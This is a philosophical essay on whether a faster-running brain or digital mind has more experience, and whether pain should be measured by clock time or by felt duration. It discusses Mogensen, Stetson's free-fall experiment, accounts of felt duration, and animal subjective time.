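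Seth passes on the philosopher Ned Block's reply that if consciousness depends on what a brain is made of, the replacement does affect the person's experience, so assuming otherwise begs the question. Seth adds that the person needn't notice, because experience can change without the person experiencing the change. An absolutist can consistently say the same about speed, but must then accept that Simone could go on reporting experiences after she had stopped having them.

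Experiments on ordinary brains might provide some indirect evidence. If researchers found that people lose consciousness whenever feedback between two brain areas takes longer than 300 ms, they could cool the brain enough to slow most of its processes by a factor of 1.4. If the limit rose to 420 ms, that would suggest the limit depends on a ratio. If it stayed at 300 ms, that would look like evidence for an absolute limit.

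A relativist could answer that some process which hadn't slowed down must have kept the limit at 300 ms, and that what matters is the ratio between the feedback and that process. Relativists can always give this answer, because people's reports can change only if something in their brains works differently. But if the limit were 300 ms in every species and at every temperature, and relativists had to find a different process to explain it each time, clock time would be the simpler explanation. Preserved brain rhythms aren't yet enough to show this, since they have other explanations.

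An absolutist could also look for a physical effect that depends on speed itself. Seth mentions theories on which the brain's electromagnetic fields are the physical basis of consciousness. A changing current induces an electric field whose strength is proportional to how quickly the current changes. If the same currents in a brain rose and fell a thousand times as fast, the fields they induced would be about a thousand times as strong, even if the cells fired in the same pattern. A theory that tied experience to the strength of those fields would give a physical reason for speed to matter.

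Researchers could try to test such a theory at ordinary speeds by changing the fields and seeing whether experience changed. This would be difficult, because people could report a change only if the fields also affected their nerve cells, and then the effect on the nerve cells might explain the result. If the theory did well anyway, we would have some reason to believe what it implied about much faster brains, although no report from a fast brain could confirm it.

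## Does a faster mind have more experience?

Suppose that a brain running a thousand times faster than yours has experiences, and that its toothache feels just like yours at every stage. On the relative view, after an hour by the clock it has had a thousand hours' worth of toothache, or about six weeks' worth, because it has gone through everything your brain would go through in six weeks. An absolutist about amount would say it has had an hour's worth.

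People who prefer the larger figure often say the pain counts as six weeks because it feels like six weeks. This explanation requires an account of felt duration. Felt duration isn't the same as judged duration, because a wrong belief about how long a pain lasted doesn't make the pain better or worse.

### When time seems to slow down

The most dramatic reports of a change in felt duration come from people who thought they were about to die. In interviews by Noyes and Kletti, cited in Phillips's *Perceiving the Passing of Time* (2013), 78% of such people said time had passed differently, almost always more slowly. One driver said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes.

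Time may seem to slow down in danger because the brain samples the world more often, as a high-speed camera takes more pictures per second. The extra pictures let slow-motion film show details that are normally too quick to see. If this explanation is right, frightened people should be able to see faster changes than usual.

*Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* (Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman, 2007) reports an experiment in which people were dropped backwards off a tower into a net 31 metres below. The fall lasted 2.49 seconds. Each person wore a small display on one forearm that alternated between digits and their negative image. People can read the digits when the alternation is slow, but when it is fast, the two images blend into a uniform glow.

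Before the fall, the team shortened the display's alternation period in steps of 6 ms until each person failed to read the digits three times in a row. For the fall, they set the display one step faster. For example, if someone could read the digits at 54 ms but not at 48 ms, the display would alternate every 42 ms. With a 36% speed-up in vision, 42 ms would be like a normal period of about 57 ms, which that person could read.

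The 36% comes from a separate measurement. Seven people watched someone else fall, then imagined falling themselves and timed the imagined fall with a stopwatch. The average was 2.17 seconds. After their own fall, they timed it from memory, and the average was 2.96 seconds.

If vision had sped up as much as these estimates grew, people should have read the digits with about 79% accuracy. They did much worse, and no better than people who did the same task on the ground. This is good evidence against the camera explanation, at least for vision.

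The duration result is weaker. Only seven people took part, and they always estimated the imagined fall before the remembered one. Their first estimates were 13% too short and their second 19% too long, so part of the increase came from underestimating the fall beforehand.

Stetson and colleagues concluded that time slows down in memory, not in perception. They suggest that fear makes the brain store richer memories, which people later take as a sign that more time passed. But participants made the stopwatch estimates after the fall, so the estimates can't show how long it felt while it was happening.

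An older experiment that Phillips cites collected judgements during the frightening event. In 1961, Langer and colleagues moved people towards or away from a precipice and asked them to say when five seconds had passed. On average, people moving towards the edge answered after 3.37 seconds, and those moving away answered after 4.22 seconds. A richer memory of a finished event can't easily explain that difference, although the answers are judgements, not direct measures of feeling.

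Asking people whether time really felt slow doesn't help much either. Scientific American's *Why Time ‘Slows’ When You’re in Danger* describes an unpublished poll about 280 experiences of slowed time, in which 87% of respondents believed that the slowing was real and happened during the event. Someone whose memory had lengthened the event afterwards would presumably believe the same. Dennett and Kinsbourne raised this problem about colour phi.

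Buckley (2014), in *Slow time perception can be learned*, lists four possible explanations for why time seems to slow down. The senses might record more, the brain might use more of what they record, the brain might process it faster, or memory might store it more densely. The free-fall experiment is evidence mainly against the first explanation. *Expansion and Compression of Time Correlate with Information Processing* links longer-seeming durations to better processing of unexpected stimuli, so the explanation may differ between surprise and fear.

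### Three accounts of felt duration

Phillips questions the assumption by Stetson's team that danger could change how long an event seems in perception only by sharpening the senses. On his account, people perceive how long events last relative to their own thinking, imagining and remembering. Suppose a climber normally has three thoughts a second but has thirty during a one-second fall. Even if her vision hasn't changed, she would experience the fall as lasting as long as thirty thoughts, which normally take her ten seconds.

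People who have been in accidents often say both that the world slowed down and that their minds sped up, though either alone would account for the experience. Of the people in Noyes and Kletti's interviews who expected to die, 68% said their thoughts had sped up. Phillips suggests that people have learned to judge a second by two standards, how much they usually think in that time and how much usually happens around them. In an accident the two standards give different results, so people describe the same experience in both ways.

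*Time Slows Down during Accidents* (Arstila 2012) offers a similar account. According to Mogensen, the main difference is that Arstila thinks people notice the speed of their minds indirectly, for instance from how often they can shift attention or react to something new.

Felt duration might instead depend on how many units of experience a person has. Merino-Rajme (2014), in *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration*, calls these units quanta. Each is a separate experience of the specious present, and whatever fills one seems to take one unit of felt time. A longer event's felt length depends on how many quanta it spans, and a shorter event's on how much of a quantum it seems to fill. A five-second tune would feel ten units long if each quantum took half a second, and twenty if quanta came twice as fast.

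Merino-Rajme thinks people keep a rough count of their quanta. Mogensen replies that a person could have more quanta in a minute without being aware of any. They would instead notice finer detail, such as a fly changing course in mid-air. The account also depends on experience coming in separate units, which is far from certain. In her later paper *The Fragmentation of Felt Time*, Merino-Rajme asks why time seems to pass quickly for someone absorbed in music, when following music requires experiencing time. She proposes that close attention breaks felt time into fragments.

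The philosopher Geoffrey Lee is more sceptical about felt duration. He imagines two people with normal senses, Quickly and Slowly. A one-second tone seems to Slowly the way a two-second tone seems to Quickly. Each is named for how fast the world seems to go, so Slowly has the faster brain if the difference comes from brain speed.

Phillips's *The significance of temporal experience* explains that it is natural to think a hummingbird, or a person whose brain had sped up uniformly, would experience events much as we experience slower ones. But it is hard to say what this means if nobody is misperceiving anything. Lee's chapter "Making Sense of Subjective Time" (2017) asks what such a difference in experience could consist in.

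One answer is that Quickly and Slowly each experience durations relative to some process in their own heads. Lee (2017), in *Explaining away temporal flow*, agrees with the philosopher Simon Prosser that it is very hard to say which process. He also doubts that the answer would explain how a duration feels. Suppose the brain keeps time like an hourglass, and Slowly's sand falls twice as fast as Quickly's. The same amount has then fallen after one second for Slowly and after two for Quickly. Lee thinks we can say at best that this amount of sand represents whatever duration normally produces it, which doesn't tell us why the experience feels as it does.

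Lee has also argued that a stretch of experience has no built-in felt length in addition to its length in minutes. Ten minutes of pain can still seem long or short when you look back over them, even while the pain continues.

If the whole stream of experience stretched whenever something seemed to last longer, lights should seem to flicker more slowly and sounds should drop in pitch, as in a slowed-down film. Stetson and colleagues cite a study in which neither happened. This is some evidence that the brain has several ways of timing events, and that one can change without the others. If so, there may be no single felt duration for a faster mind to have more of.

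### The case for counting subjective time

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have proposed that when the duration of an experience matters morally, its subjective duration is what counts. If a simulated brain ran a million times faster than ours, an 80-year life would take about 42 minutes. One machine could run 12,500 such lives, or a million years of subjective experience, in a single year of clock time.

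Carl Shulman and Bostrom argued in 2021 that digital minds might have a superhuman capacity for welfare (how well a life goes for the one living it) and could account for most future well-being. Mogensen points out that one of their several reasons, the speed of such minds, assumes that welfare depends on felt duration.

Felt duration might also explain why, as some philosophers think, an hour of intense happiness can't make up for an hour of equally intense suffering. Time tends to feel slower when people are in pain and faster when they are happy. If the bad hour feels like 80 minutes and the good one like 45, perhaps the bad hour was longer in experience. Mogensen mentions this as a reason to care about the question, though he rejects the view that felt duration is the right measure.

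For many people, the most persuasive argument comes from the case of Simone, whose simulated life feels the same to her at every speed. If her experiences are therefore equally good or bad for her in every run, clock time can't be the right measure of her pains and pleasures, because it differs enormously between runs. Mogensen accepts that felt duration would be a plausible explanation if the runs were equally good for her, but he denies that they are.

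### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen first asks whether felt duration would matter if any of the accounts of it were true. On the thought-speed account, a pain feels longer when thoughts race during it. He finds it hard to see why that alone would make the pain worse. Racing thoughts might well increase dread or draw attention to the pain, but then the pain would be worse because it was more intense.

Mogensen thinks we can't take the number of units of experience as a basic measure, though it looks more promising because more units of pain sound like more pain. He thinks a mind could also be continuous, with no separate units. If we count one unit for as long as such a mind stays conscious, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. If we count none, or infinitely many, the comparison fails in other ways. So he thinks we need a reason why dividing a pain into more units would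 make it worse.

He considers two possible reasons. The first is that faster units might reveal more detail. Suppose a pain keeps switching between intensities of 2 and 8, and its badness is the square of its intensity. Someone who feels every change suffers an average badness of 34, halfway between 4 and 64. If slower perception blurs the same pain into a steady 5, its badness is only 25. But a pain that really is steady at 5 has a badness of 25 at either speed, so this can't show that faster minds suffer more in general.

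The second possible reason is that there might be gaps between units. Suppose each percept of pain lasts *x*, and an unconscious gap of length *y* follows it. Pain then fills only part of the time:

*x* / (*x* + *y*)

If percepts come more often but each still lasts *x*, the gaps shrink, so more of each minute contains pain. Once the gaps are gone, pain fills all the time and can't fill any more. The most that faster percepts can multiply the pain by is therefore

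1 ÷ [*x* / (*x* + *y*)] = (*x* + *y*) / *x* = 1 + *y*/*x*

With percepts of 50 ms and gaps of 50 ms, the limit is 1 + 50/50 = 2:

| Percepts per second | Gap between percepts | Pain in one second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 ms | 500 ms |
| 15 | about 17 ms | 750 ms |
| 20 | none | 1,000 ms |

Nobody knows the real values of *x* and *y*, or whether there are gaps at all. But a mind could suffer a million times as much per second in this way only if percepts normally filled just a millionth of our waking lives. If we had one percept every 100 ms, each would last a ten-millionth of a second.

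All this assumes that percepts last just as long in clock time when they come more often, and Mogensen says he knows of no reason to believe that. In a brain that ran twice as fast throughout, both the percepts and the gaps would shrink to 25 ms. There would be 20 percepts a second, but they would still add up to 500 ms of pain. The calculation therefore doesn't support counting subjective time. As Mogensen points out, it measures pain in clock time and only corrects a mistake about how much of that time the pain fills.

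If percepts took no time, we couldn't add up their durations. We could only count them, and a faster brain would have more. But to conclude that it has more experience, we would have to assume that the number of percepts matters in itself, which Mogensen rejects.

### Which moments should we compare?

Mogensen then considers the claim that Simone's lives must be equally good because she can't tell them apart. The lives match only if we compare them at the same stages, and he thinks choosing this comparison already assumes that subjective time is what counts.

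We might avoid choosing by saying that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is *some* way to pair up their moments so that the subject can't tell any pair apart. In reply, Mogensen imagines a mind that feels a constant pain for one second and then stops existing. It remembers only the last few milliseconds, just enough to have a specious present. Another mind of the same kind feels the same pain for two seconds.

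We can pair each moment *t* of the one-second pain with the moment 2*t* of the two-second pain, so that 0.3 seconds goes with 0.6 seconds. Neither mind can tell the paired moments apart, because every moment is the same. Yet two seconds of pain are surely worse than one. So two experiences can be indistinguishable in this sense without being equally bad.

This is a good objection to the argument from indistinguishability, but a relativist can agree that the two-second pain is worse. Both minds run at the same speed, so the longer pain involves twice as much activity in whatever produces it. The absolute and relative views disagree only about a third case, in which a mind takes two seconds to go through what the first mind went through in one:

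| Case | Clock time | Activity producing the pain | Worse than the first on the relative view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second at normal speed | 1 s | 1 unit | – |
| Two seconds at normal speed | 2 s | 2 units | Yes |
| The first case at half speed | 2 s | 1 unit | No |

Mogensen's example is the second case, and our confidence about it doesn't carry over to the third. The example would be a problem for the relative view only if nothing at all changed while the mind was in pain, because a relativist would then have no internal process with which to measure the extra second.

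### Two brains with the same headache

A relativist can also argue without relying on simulations, which many people doubt could be conscious. Suppose Quickly and Slowly are living people, and every process in Slowly's brain runs twice as fast as in Quickly's. Each has a headache of the same steady intensity for an hour. Slowly goes through as much as Quickly would in two hours, and most people would probably rather have Quickly's headache.

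Mogensen could reply that Slowly's extra thoughts don't in themselves make her pain worse. But the processes that produce the pain also run twice as fast, so his objection to the thought-speed account doesn't settle this case. He would have to say that the headaches are equally bad simply because both last an hour.

Speeding up the surroundings too removes the mismatch between brain and world. Phillips discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of Speeded-Up Earth, where everything happens twice as fast as it does here. Oscar lives on ordinary Earth and his counterpart, Fast Oscar, on Speeded-Up Earth. Phillips thinks their awareness of duration would be exactly the same, though Peacocke uses the example to argue that it would differ. Lee likewise accepts that his slowed-down twin on a slowed-down Earth would experience durations just as Lee does, because duration experience depends on how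 a brain's states work together.

If Oscar's headache lasts an hour, Fast Oscar's lasts half an hour. If suffering is measured by clock time, Fast Oscar suffers half as much, although he has the same thoughts, makes the same complaints and waits just as impatiently for a painkiller to work. Phillips and Lee are discussing what duration is like, not how much pain there is, so Mogensen can agree with them about the two men's experiences but would still have to accept that Oscar's headache is twice as bad.

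Mogensen asks whether each account of felt duration describes something that seems important once we understand it clearly. A relativist can also apply this test to clock time. Suppose two lives contain the same sequence of pains, thoughts and hopes, and differ only in how much clock time they take. It is at least as hard to see why that difference would matter. We are sure that longer pains are worse, but in ordinary life a longer pain also involves more brain activity, so we can't tell from that conviction whether the clock time or the brain activity matters.

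Measuring experience by the clock also has a strange practical consequence. Suppose someone has a fixed amount of computing for simulating happy people, and the simulations really are happy. Slower simulations stay happy for longer, so if only clock time counts, that person should run each one as slowly as possible. By the same reasoning, an engineer who slowed an hour of Simone's toothache to a thousandth of its normal speed would make it a thousand times worse for her, without changing anything she thought or said about it.

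Someone who accepts the clock measure might accept these results. A longer rope contains more rope even if its pattern is stretched evenly to fit, and perhaps a longer pain likewise contains more pain. The relative view also has a problem with very different minds, because it needs a way to compare how much activity they contain. Mogensen raises this problem for the thought-speed account, suggesting that we may have no more basis for the comparison than for asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. The problem doesn't arise for Simone's runs, which contain exactly the same activity, but it does for a person and a hummingbird.

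Mogensen's case against felt duration is therefore stronger than his case for clock time. He shows that felt duration isn't a good measure of how bad a pain is on two of the leading accounts of felt duration. But a relativist can measure pain by the activity that produces it, without assuming that experience has a felt length.

### Do some animals live through more time?

In 2020 Jason Schukraft of Rethink Priorities estimated a chance of about 70% that species differ in their subjective experience of time in morally relevant ways. One reason is that some animals take in and respond to information far faster than we do. An assassin fly's hunt takes about a quarter of a second, and people can hardly follow it without a slow-motion recording. If such animals live through more subjective time in a day, we may underestimate how much their lives contain by measuring them in clock time.

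This wouldn't mean that time seems slow to a fly. When people say that time drags or races, they are comparing an experience with what is normal for them, and a fly's usual pace presumably seems neither fast nor slow to it. Mogensen suggests looking for whatever changes in a person when time seems to slow down, then asking whether its normal level differs between species.

Flicker-fusion frequency is a poor candidate. Stetson's team tested a very similar measure, how fast a display could alternate before people stopped seeing its separate images. It did not improve during falls that people later judged to have lasted longer. If the thought-speed account explains why accidents seem slow, flicker fusion doesn't measure the relevant change, because thoughts can speed up while vision stays the same. Flicker fusion fits better with Merino-Rajme's account, but only if the rate at which a flickering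 light starts to look steady indicates how often new units of experience begin.

Flicker fusion thresholds also differ between people, which is another reason to doubt that they measure felt duration. If they did, someone who still sees flicker at 60 Hz would experience about 1.7 times as much time as someone who stops seeing it at 35 Hz. That is hard to believe, because two such people can hold a conversation without either finding the other slow.

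Schukraft's 70% also depends on two separate claims: that subjective time differs between species, and that the difference matters morally. Mogensen could accept the first and reject the second. A relativist who measures pain by the activity that produces it would want evidence of how fast an animal's pain processes run, and the speed of its vision may be a poor guide to that.
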